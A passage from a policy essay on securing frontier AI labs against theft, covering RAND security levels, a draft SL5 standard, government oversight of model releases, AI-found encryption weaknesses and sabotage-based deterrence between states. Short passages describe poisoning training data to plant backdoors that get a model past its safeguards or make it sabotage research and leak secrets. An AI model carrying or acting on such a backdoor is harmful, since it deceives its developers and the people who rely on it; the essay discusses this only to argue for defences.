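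The first two insight levels are mostly good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many labs may already follow it. ISL3 bans personal devices for AI research and adds software that monitors employees for unusual behaviour. At ISL4, employees must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and be searched or scanned when they leave a secure workspace. They can work remotely only from approved places, and they cannot use AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. At ISL5, they cannot work on protected methods from home, and the lab may provide living quarters on site.

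Experts from intelligence agencies mostly considered shielded, soundproof rooms essential for defending against a state, but some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the expense. Hardly anyone disputed that the strictest measures would slow research.

### A standard for the highest level

RAND's levels describe a goal and a sample set of measures. Thiergart and colleagues are turning the highest level into detailed requirements that a lab could build to. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that draws on about 100 specialists, including security engineers from frontier labs. Their first draft, from March 2026, covers only the work that labs have to start years in advance. They designed it mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research, whose models may be worth more for its own research than as products.

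The standard requires all work on the protected models to take place on an air-gapped network. The network can connect several sites, but only through encrypted links. Within it, the weights stay in even more isolated "weight enclaves", each of which must fit in a single facility. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed can run there. Any transfer over the enclave's data limit must leave on an encrypted disk.

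The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety rules require them, and nobody may bring in a phone or any other wireless device. Visitors pass through two doors that open one at a time. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times. Metal enclosures around the computers reduce the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion.

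Outside data is also dangerous because an attacker could hide instructions in training text that later cause the model to sabotage research or leak secrets. The standard requires labs to isolate all outside data until they have screened it, but nobody can yet screen it reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

Four kinds of preparation take the longest:

- Builders have to include shielding, thick walls and protected cables in the original construction as far as possible.
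- Chipmakers need years to develop security features, and must add them before a design goes into production.
- Labs have to set up a vetting system and work out what the law allows them to ask and monitor.
- Buyers have to investigate their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, before they order the hardware.

The task force wants this groundwork finished by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, because the task force itself considers it likely in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the current path, labs will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass a team of the best human researchers in 2027. On those dates, the model most worth stealing would exist for a year or two before the defences designed for it were ready.

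The standard might also prevent a lab from training one model across several data centres, because the centres would have to exchange huge amounts of data constantly. The drafters suggest, as one possibility, exchanging updates once a day on encrypted disks. They are still looking for evidence on whether long-distance links can be made safe enough to make this unnecessary.

### A fortress for finished models

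A data centre that only runs finished models is simpler to protect, because its software seldom has to change. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities of this kind, which divide the system into strictly separate parts and connect them through data diodes.

A data diode is a link that carries information in only one direction. It might have a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so hackers could not reverse the direction by changing the software. Questions could enter the data centre through one diode and answers could leave through another, where the operator could check and limit the answers. For the most sensitive components, the designers would also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system does what its specification requires.

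RAND believes that operators could build these centres now with proven technology, and recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. Such strong protection requires fixed software, few connections and very restricted access, so RAND proposes the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not expect them to suit most commercial uses. The centres would protect a finished model well, but a thief could still steal the methods from the lab that trained it.

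### How Aschenbrenner's list compares

Aschenbrenner's 2024 list included most of what later went into the SL5 standard, partly because he used RAND's report as his guide. He called for air-gapped data centres guarded like military bases, better confidential computing and close inspection of the whole hardware supply chain. Researchers would work in rooms built for handling secret intelligence, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. A body such as the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying service, would regularly try to break in to test the defences.

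His list is stricter. He wanted several people to approve any code before it ran, whereas Thiergart and colleagues let AI systems run their own unreviewed experiments on confined machines outside the enclaves. Without that exception, an automated lab would spend its time waiting for people to approve code.

He also wanted data centres that run models to have the same protection as those that train them. This makes sense, because both hold a copy of the weights. But a model that millions of people can use over the internet cannot run on a network with no outside connection. A lab that followed his whole list would have to keep its best model off the public market, or sell access only to customers who could reach it through something like RAND's fortified data centre.

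Aschenbrenner thought labs should protect their methods first, because they were already inventing the techniques that would lead to human-level AI. He predicted that crucial breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Some thefts and leaks are known, but beyond those the public record cannot show whether he was right, because a stolen idea is hard to tell from one that Chinese researchers developed themselves.

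### Where the labs stand

According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind admitted in 2024 that it was at level 0 on its own security scale of 0 to 4. He considered DeepMind perhaps the best protected AI lab.

The companies have improved since then. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026, puts the leading labs at roughly SL3. At that level they should be able to stop criminal gangs and most insiders, but not a capable state. This is an outsider's estimate, not based on a test or an audit.

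Anthropic's own documents, as the essay describes them, are consistent with this. According to its February 2026 risk report, the company allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, but it does this through its network, whereas SL4 requires limits in the hardware. Its published safety roadmap shows a clear gap between its present security and its goals for about a year later.

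OpenAI has published less about its defences. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous abilities, requires extra security during development for any model that reaches or is about to reach the "Critical" threshold, even if OpenAI never releases it. The essay finds few details about what this security would involve or when it would start. Some internal models might also never get the tests that would show they had reached the threshold.

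Earlier commitments were weaker still. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for making no concrete security commitments for comparable models. That criticism dates from 2025, so it is better evidence of the companies' priorities than of their present defences.

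In the spring of 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked drafts and source code, which good routine security should prevent. These lapses also suggest that SL3 is a generous estimate for a whole company. Companies guard their weights more carefully than their documents, so a lab's know-how can be much less secure even when its weights are fairly secure.

The essay proposes starting with the most dangerous internal models, such as versions without safeguards that staff use for testing. The company would give these at least SL4 protection and use the experience to raise security elsewhere. This would cost less than locking down the whole company at once, but it would do little to protect algorithmic insights, which many employees need for work on every model.

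### What security costs

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, but investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in March 2026. Labs may find the loss of speed harder to accept than the expense.

Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow a frontier lab. Aschenbrenner's figure of 90 per cent of normal speed is an illustration. The table shows how different slowdowns would affect a seven-month lead if China kept progressing at the Americans' former speed and stole nothing.

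| Speed under strict security | Progress lost each year | Time until a seven-month lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 months | almost 6 years |
| 70% | 3.6 months | about 2 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 14 months |

A 10 per cent slowdown would be worth accepting if it prevented even one major theft. At half speed, the lab would lose its lead in little more than a year even if spies stole nothing. The table is somewhat too pessimistic, because Chinese labs learn from American models and would probably slow down as well if there were less to copy. It also assumes that the slowdown stays constant. If AI systems did most of the research inside the secure network, strict security might slow the lab less, because travel rules and windowless rooms would not affect them.

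A lock-down would also slow safety research. Scientists who study a model's inner workings need direct access to the weights, so they would have to work in the enclaves, where they could not write a few lines of code and immediately try them out. Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly to leave time for such research, and the delays would use up some of that time.

A single company also has little reason to tighten security first, because slowing down would help its competitors, while a theft would harm the whole country. Nevo therefore proposes that the government develop the necessary tools and build prototypes now, without requiring anyone to use them yet. Aschenbrenner would rather labs tighten security gradually, because he expects a sudden crackdown during an arms race to do far more damage to research.

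### Can anyone reach SL5?

Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier model while protecting it from a top-priority state operation. RAND's later design suggests that operators could now build such a facility for finished models, but nobody has shown that a whole research lab can work this way. Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST, the American standards agency, is looking for threats to AI data centres and gaps in their protection, but its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was still a first public draft in July.

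AI is also making attackers more capable. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. RAND defines its classes of attacker by people, time and money, and an attacker with the same resources can do more hacking now than in 2024. A criminal gang with a strong model might soon be able to attack like a small state, so a lab that stayed at SL3 would become less secure every month. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but Nevo expects them to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they have to test each change before they rely on it.

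A lab's staff may be its weakest point. A company can interview applicants' friends, check public records and give applicants a long questionnaire modelled on the government's, but it cannot search intelligence files for their foreign contacts. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can watch its staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5, and list government help as an open question.

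An unnamed security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if this were its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent. This is one person's estimate, but it fits RAND's view that companies aiming for ISL4 or ISL5 would probably need to work with the national-security agencies.

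Intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches too. RAND's examples include the NSA and the CIA, both of which lost hacking tools. Foreign hackers also stole about 22 million of the American government's security-clearance records, which contained personal information that helps spy agencies find people to blackmail. Government help would bring a lab better vetting, secret warnings about foreign operations and the power to imprison leakers, but it would not make theft impossible.

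A lab may not need perfect security. Aschenbrenner observes that its defences only have to stay ahead of the effort China is actually making, and in 2024 he thought China was not yet trying its hardest. Even defences that a state could eventually defeat might delay it by a year, and during an intelligence explosion a model stolen a year late could be almost worthless.

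## How much control should governments take over the labs?

A lab that wants its government's help against foreign spies has to give that government access. Many people who favour such help also want officials to decide when a lab may release a model, or who may use it. Those powers may be justified for other reasons, but most of them do little to prevent theft.

| Measure | Protection against foreign spies | Power for the government |
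|---|---|---|
| Warnings, vetting and advice | Useful, if the lab acts on them | Small, though vetting gives officials a say over who works there |
| Binding security standards | Potentially large | Officials can inspect a lab and punish it for weak security |
| Access before release | None directly, and it opens another route for theft | Officials learn early what a model can do and can press for a delay |
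| Control over users | Hinders distillation, but does not protect weights or methods | Officials choose which companies and customers benefit |
| Control over research topics | Fewer people know of a dangerous discovery | Officials can stop a line of research |
| A state-led project | Potentially large, but everything worth stealing is in one place | The state commands the technology itself |

### Warnings, vetting and advice

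In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his July 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, David Feith argues for the lightest approach. He says that during the Cold War, much of America's most sensitive technology was in government laboratories and military sites that the security services already guarded, but private companies now hold an extraordinary share of it. He proposes a "security compact" in which the government would give frontier labs secret warnings, help with vetting, and investigators after a break-in. In return, the labs would meet serious standards for access, monitoring and outside suppliers.

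Feith would also offer help to start-ups that cross a "counterintelligence threshold", the point at which their technology becomes worth a spy agency's attention. Companies would take on stronger duties only if they accepted classified information or sensitive contracts.

Only a government is likely to learn that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone inside a lab. After the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, the company concluded on its own that no foreign state was involved. If it had had the kind of official contact Feith proposes, someone with access to intelligence files could have checked that conclusion.

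But a lab can ignore advice, and its security staff may be unable to share a secret warning with colleagues who lack clearances. The government also has few people who understand the technology. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has 20 to 30 full-time employees and has received only $30 million since 2023. Mahmood testified to Congress in April for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and suggests giving CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year.

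Some of CAISI's tasks come from the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan mainly aimed to remove regulations and speed up construction, but it also told agencies to help labs guard against hackers and disloyal employees. Technology companies welcomed the promised cuts to regulation, and even some AI safety advocates gave the plan qualified support, according to Just Security.

Vetting is the part of this package that could give officials the most power. Mahmood reports that about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and argues that Chinese law leaves the Chinese citizens among them little choice but to help Beijing's spies. Beijing's legal power to demand help is little evidence of how many researchers comply. If government vetters disqualified researchers for their nationality, they could remove a large part of a lab's best staff.

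### Binding security standards

A rule for all labs removes the disadvantage of being the first to tighten security, at least within one country.

Congress has taken a small step in this direction. In its defence act for 2026, it told the Pentagon to write a framework for the digital and physical security of AI, but it set no deadline, and the Pentagon had published nothing by April. The framework would apply only to labs with Pentagon contracts. Mahmood wants Congress to demand standards within months, to consider extending them to every American frontier lab, and to make labs report attempted break-ins by foreign states. He also suggests that the NSA should attack the labs' defences in voluntary exercises, and that the law should protect employees who report weak security.

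His standards would cover sabotage as well as theft. In 2025 a researcher planted text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek unknowingly trained R1 on it. This gave the researcher a hidden way past the model's safeguards, at almost no cost. In another experiment, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a back door in a model with 13 billion parameters, and the number needed did not rise with model size. An intelligence agency could presumably do at least as well.

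Written standards can fall behind the attackers they are meant to stop, and a lab can prove compliance more easily than security. It also matters who inspects the labs. The Pentagon has the expertise, but it also buys AI and has spent much of 2026 in court against one of the labs it would inspect.

The White House has so far relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the pact as formalized self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

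### Government access before release

The administration has moved faster on access to models than on lab security. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the NSA director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. According to BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

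Early access lets officials find out what a model can do and warn banks, hospitals and power companies before criminals can use it. The order also creates a clearing house where companies and agencies can coordinate fixes for software flaws. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order provides the basis for a workable system but should have been mandatory. Reckless developers most need checking, and they can ignore a voluntary scheme.

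The James Madison Institute, which favours limited government, objects that any choke point over releases will "inevitably become a tool of political power". It points out that CAISI already tests models by agreement, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's since 2024, and that labs could share important new models a few weeks early without a new law. On paper, the order describes a similar arrangement, but it puts a spy agency in charge of the threshold and keeps the tests secret.

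The 30 days begin only when a developer plans to share a model, so they would never begin for a lab that kept its best model for its own research. Both the supporters and the critics concentrate on release, but during an intelligence explosion, that unreleased model would be the one most worth stealing and the one its owners could most easily misuse. The order lets a developer ask officials about a model still under development but does not require it to.

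### Control over who may use a model

The order rules out a licensing requirement. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all and said such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully create a permit system without using an existing statute or persuading Congress to pass a new one.

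On 12 June the Commerce Department used an existing statute to apply export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July, so Americans lost access as well.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The administration cleared the model for general release on 8 July. OpenAI had formally agreed to the delay, but a competitor had just lost two products. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework voluntary in name only.

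The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticizes the president, but VandeHei, who admires the government's recent cooperation with the labs, describes something similar in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

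The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing to enforce a request for information about the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

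A government that restricts access to an American model can give defenders months to prepare, but probably not years. About five months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected companies, a Chinese model that anyone could download roughly matched its hacking ability.

The restrictions also hinder distillation. American agencies accuse Moonshot of copying from Fable 5. Moonshot had at most about six weeks to do so before it released Kimi K3, and Fable 5's 19-day withdrawal cut that to less than four. The withdrawal did not make theft by someone inside the lab any harder.

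Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. A short delay would probably hurt a lab's sales more than its research, because its staff can keep using the model. Repeated or unpredictable delays would be worse, because investors and foreign customers could no longer count on a product being available.

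Secrecy makes political abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's campaign a powerful model before an election and withholds it from the other party. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but without published rules, outsiders could not tell if it had. The center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to make that power temporary and subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

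### When a lab refuses its government

The longest dispute between a lab and the American government is about how the government may use AI, rather than about espionage. In early 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials keep a supplier's products out of defence work. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems one day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

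The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

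The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that an army cannot plan around a system whose maker might change or withdraw it during a war. Mahmood notes that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has also named disloyal employees and poisoned models at AI companies as obstacles to using AI. But every AI supplier can influence its own models, so the court's reasoning could apply to any lab that quarrels with the government. That reasoning also weakens the contract limits that Forethought proposed as a safeguard against coups.

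The designation did nothing to protect Anthropic's secrets. It may have made them harder to protect, because the security framework Congress ordered applies only to Pentagon contractors.

### The encryption discoveries

In late 2026 the government reportedly tried to influence what labs may study. AI had become good at finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one finding that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

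The discoveries that followed were more sensitive. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to a *New York Times* report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Some intelligence officials feared China would steal the results.

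On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics. It disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption systems now in use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

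Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). It is therefore still unclear whether the labs stopped any work.

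Secrecy is easier to justify for code-breaking methods than for most AI research. Such a method might fill only a few pages, so restricting it to a small team is the obvious precaution. But two labs found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, which ends just under seven months after their statement. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about that long on average. Many hospitals, banks and governments will take longer to upgrade, so others may well find the weaknesses before they are ready.

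A pause would also leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that somebody else might find. The NSA has mixed motives because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, and a weakness only it knew about would be very valuable. In this case it seems to have put defence first, since VandeHei reports that the agency's public warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

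Aschenbrenner goes much further. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the American government will start some form of superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He calls it "an insane proposition" that the government would leave developing superintelligence to a start-up. He does not insist on formal nationalisation, and suggests the labs might instead work for the state as Boeing and Lockheed do, or form a joint venture with the cloud companies. A few hundred leading researchers might move to a secure site.

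He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks private companies are unfit for the task. A government project would have a military chain of command, the intelligence agencies' protection and the power to imprison people who leak. It could also end the race between American labs, in which rivals would overtake any company that paused alone for safety checks.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The proposal relied on long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and on priority access to supplies. These measures would give the labs more money and speed up their work without necessarily making them more secure. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, accepts slower research in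 order to keep secrets.

Gladstone AI, a company that advises the government on AI risks, examined the security problem in *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025). According to Mahmood, the company reported that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of frontier models. Researchers at one lab joked that their employer should call itself the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. Insiders may know of thefts that the public doesn't, but they are anonymous and their beliefs haven't been publicly confirmed. If they are right, a project that simply gathered the labs' existing staff and computers would be compromised by spies from the start.

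A takeover would also be very expensive. Basu reported in September that Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion and OpenAI a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost roughly half the federal government's annual spending. Contracts would be far cheaper, but the companies could still refuse, as Anthropic did.

Mahmood, who shares Aschenbrenner's fear of Chinese theft, opposes a government takeover because he thinks American leadership "thrives under private competition". Competing labs can try different methods, and one lab's bad decision does not hold back the whole country. A merger would also put every lab's methods in the same organisation, where one well-placed spy could do more damage. The Manhattan Project had soldiers, fences and censors, and Klaus Fuchs still gave its bomb design to the Soviet Union. A state project would not remove the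 danger of a coup either, because whoever ran the government would control the technology.

No such project existed in early December 2026. Trump has created a task force on superintelligence under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced that choice. The intelligence agencies are therefore closer to the labs than they were in 2024, as Aschenbrenner expected. But the government has mostly influenced the release of models, and the companies still guard their own buildings.

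### Britain, Europe and China

Britain relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute, which has about 11 times CAISI's funding. Britain's most important lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. The European Union's AI Act goes further by legally requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and the buildings that house them. Mahmood wants a binding duty of this kind in America, but a much more specific one.

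Neither can be sure of seeing the best American models. PPC Land reports that the European Commission had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos and confirmed an agreement on 1 June, one day before Trump signed his order. Conner notes that nobody outside the administration knows whether the secret framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

China's government already has more power over its companies. Its intelligence law requires citizens to cooperate with the security services, and companies must submit public chatbots to the authorities for review. The government has also subsidised up to half of the electricity bills of large AI data centres, according to Mahmood. But it has left the development of frontier models to competing private companies, many of which give away their models' weights.

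Mahmood warns that this could change. He cites an estimate that China as a whole owns about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google, and that supply is split among Chinese companies. Beijing could pool it in a national project and have its spy agencies support the project directly. China would gain more from such a merger than the United States would, because each of the largest American companies already has enough chips to train a frontier model on its own. An openly declared American Manhattan Project would give Beijing a strong reason to attempt one.

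## How would rivals respond to a state that was pulling ahead?

Beijing could respond to an American bid for superintelligence by starting its own national project or by attacking the American one before it succeeded. Governments have previously considered preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

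A lead in AI can cause a crisis without being decisive. If Chinese leaders believe, even wrongly, that an American lead will soon be decisive, waiting will look dangerous to them.

### Attack now or wait?

A government in this position has to compare two expected losses. Let q be its estimate of the chance that the leader will dominate it if it does nothing, and L the loss it would then suffer. Let s be the chance that an attack prevents this, and C the expected cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Waiting costs q × L. Attacking costs C, plus the same q × L if the attack fails. Attacking therefore looks better when:

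q > C / (s × L)

The table applies this to two kinds of attack, with invented figures and the loss from domination set at 100.

| Attack | Chance that it works | Expected cost | Looks better than waiting if the chance of domination exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 20% | 2 | 10% |
| Missile strike on data centres | 80% | 40 | 50% |

The figure for the missile strike assumes a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear war that the government considers twice as bad as domination. On these figures, even a mildly worried government would sabotage its rival's computers, but a government would launch missiles only if it thought domination more likely than not. A government that trusts its nuclear deterrent will put q, the probability of domination, much lower, since it expects to survive as an independent power even if it loses the race.

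The formula treats the choice as a single decision, but a government can usually wait for better information as long as it will still be able to attack later. The danger is greatest when it is about to lose that ability. Suppose the leading state is moving its data centres underground, and next year a missile strike will have only a 40 per cent chance of working. The threshold then rises to 100 per cent, so this year is the last in which a strike could make sense. The leading state's attempt to protect its project may therefore provoke an attack.

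### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any project that seems to be heading for dominance, because a superintelligence would put rivals at the leader's mercy if the leader could control it and endanger everyone if not. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and they think it already describes relations between the AI powers, because data centres are easy to spy on and damage.

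Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- Spies read developers' messages and get into their phones and buildings.
- Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run, for example by tampering with the data or making chips fail more often.
- Hackers openly attack data centres or the power stations that supply them.
- Missiles or saboteurs destroy the same targets.
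- The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. It recommends that states prepare better cyberattacks so that nobody is tempted to use missiles, and that each state make clear in advance what it would do at each step of an escalation.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and his co-authors would like a similar understanding that nobody will fortify large data centres. They would also like these centres to be built far from cities, as the superpowers' missile silos were.

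The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, whereas a saboteur has to act on a forecast, before the rival succeeds. Sabotage also only delays the rival, because a lab can repeat a ruined training run and a company can rebuild a data centre. The saboteur might have to attack again every few months, and each attack would risk starting a war.

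Sabotage is one of three parts of the strategy. The second is non-proliferation, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking the location of advanced chips, guarding model weights and screening users. The third is competitiveness. The United States would build more drones and make more of its own chips, so that a war over Taiwan could not cut off its chip supply.

The strategy Hendrycks and his co-authors propose conflicts directly with Aschenbrenner's. They point out that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be visible from space and that much of its scientific staff would have to be Chinese. They doubt that China would wait for the result without acting.

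### Would China attack, and would America back down?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the theory into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the earlier ones are true. The review draws on critics at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Delaney's own institute, and on a reply that Hendrycks co-wrote.

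| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that threats and sabotage will restrain the leader. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down. That outcome would not always mean war, since American labs might carry on in better-protected buildings. Even so, 17 per cent is a large risk for a policy meant to keep the peace. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and the claims affect one another. China is less likely to attack, for instance, if it expects the Americans to fight.

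China may not notice the danger in time. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American research fairly well, because the labs are poorly protected and an intelligence explosion would probably take months or years. It would be harder for China's government to understand what the progress means. Influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, and a government that shares those doubts could be taken by surprise even with excellent spies.

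Another weakness is that no clear red line marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs little by little, so that no step seemed worth a fight. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. NATO countries have never said exactly what a Russian jet must do before they shoot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. China could also show where its limits are by starting with small attacks.

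This reply works badly for secret sabotage. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and his co-authors count as an advantage because it hides the attacker's work. But a lab that blames a bug will not realise it has been warned. It is more dangerous for a government to mistake a bug for an attack, because it might retaliate.

The leading state could try to hide its data centres or spread them out. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that an underground centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that a project of this kind would cost several hundred billion dollars. The centre would be hard to cool and even harder to enlarge, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Spreading the training across many ordinary sites would be cheaper, but the sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data. These problems are good reasons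 to think hiding would be slow but weaker reasons to think it would fail, particularly if better methods reduced the number of chips a lab needed.

The strongest reason for China to hold back is the fear of war. Nuclear powers have so far avoided major direct wars with one another, and a missile strike on American soil would be an extraordinary break with that record. Radar operators can't tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so the damage might go much further than the attacker intended. Cyberattacks are less risky, and states already carry them out routinely. They are therefore a far more believable threat than more severe attacks such as missile strikes, but they are also the kind of sabotage that a lab can best defend against.

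If China did attack, Delaney thinks the American public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. Some polling supports this view. In an October 2026 survey quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though they might answer very differently after a foreign attack. China could make it easier for the US to back down by limiting its own AI at the same time, and a president could say that the country was slowing down for safety's sake.

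A promise not to abuse the lead would be hard to believe, because nobody could enforce it once the United States was dominant. Delaney suggests that American developers could make the promise more credible by training their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. China would still need a way to verify that the AI had been trained this way.

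The attacker might be Russia rather than China. Delaney points out that Russia has a stronger motive, since it cannot hope to catch up in AI. China can follow the leader closely and may prefer to do so as long as it believes it can.

### How lab security changes the calculation

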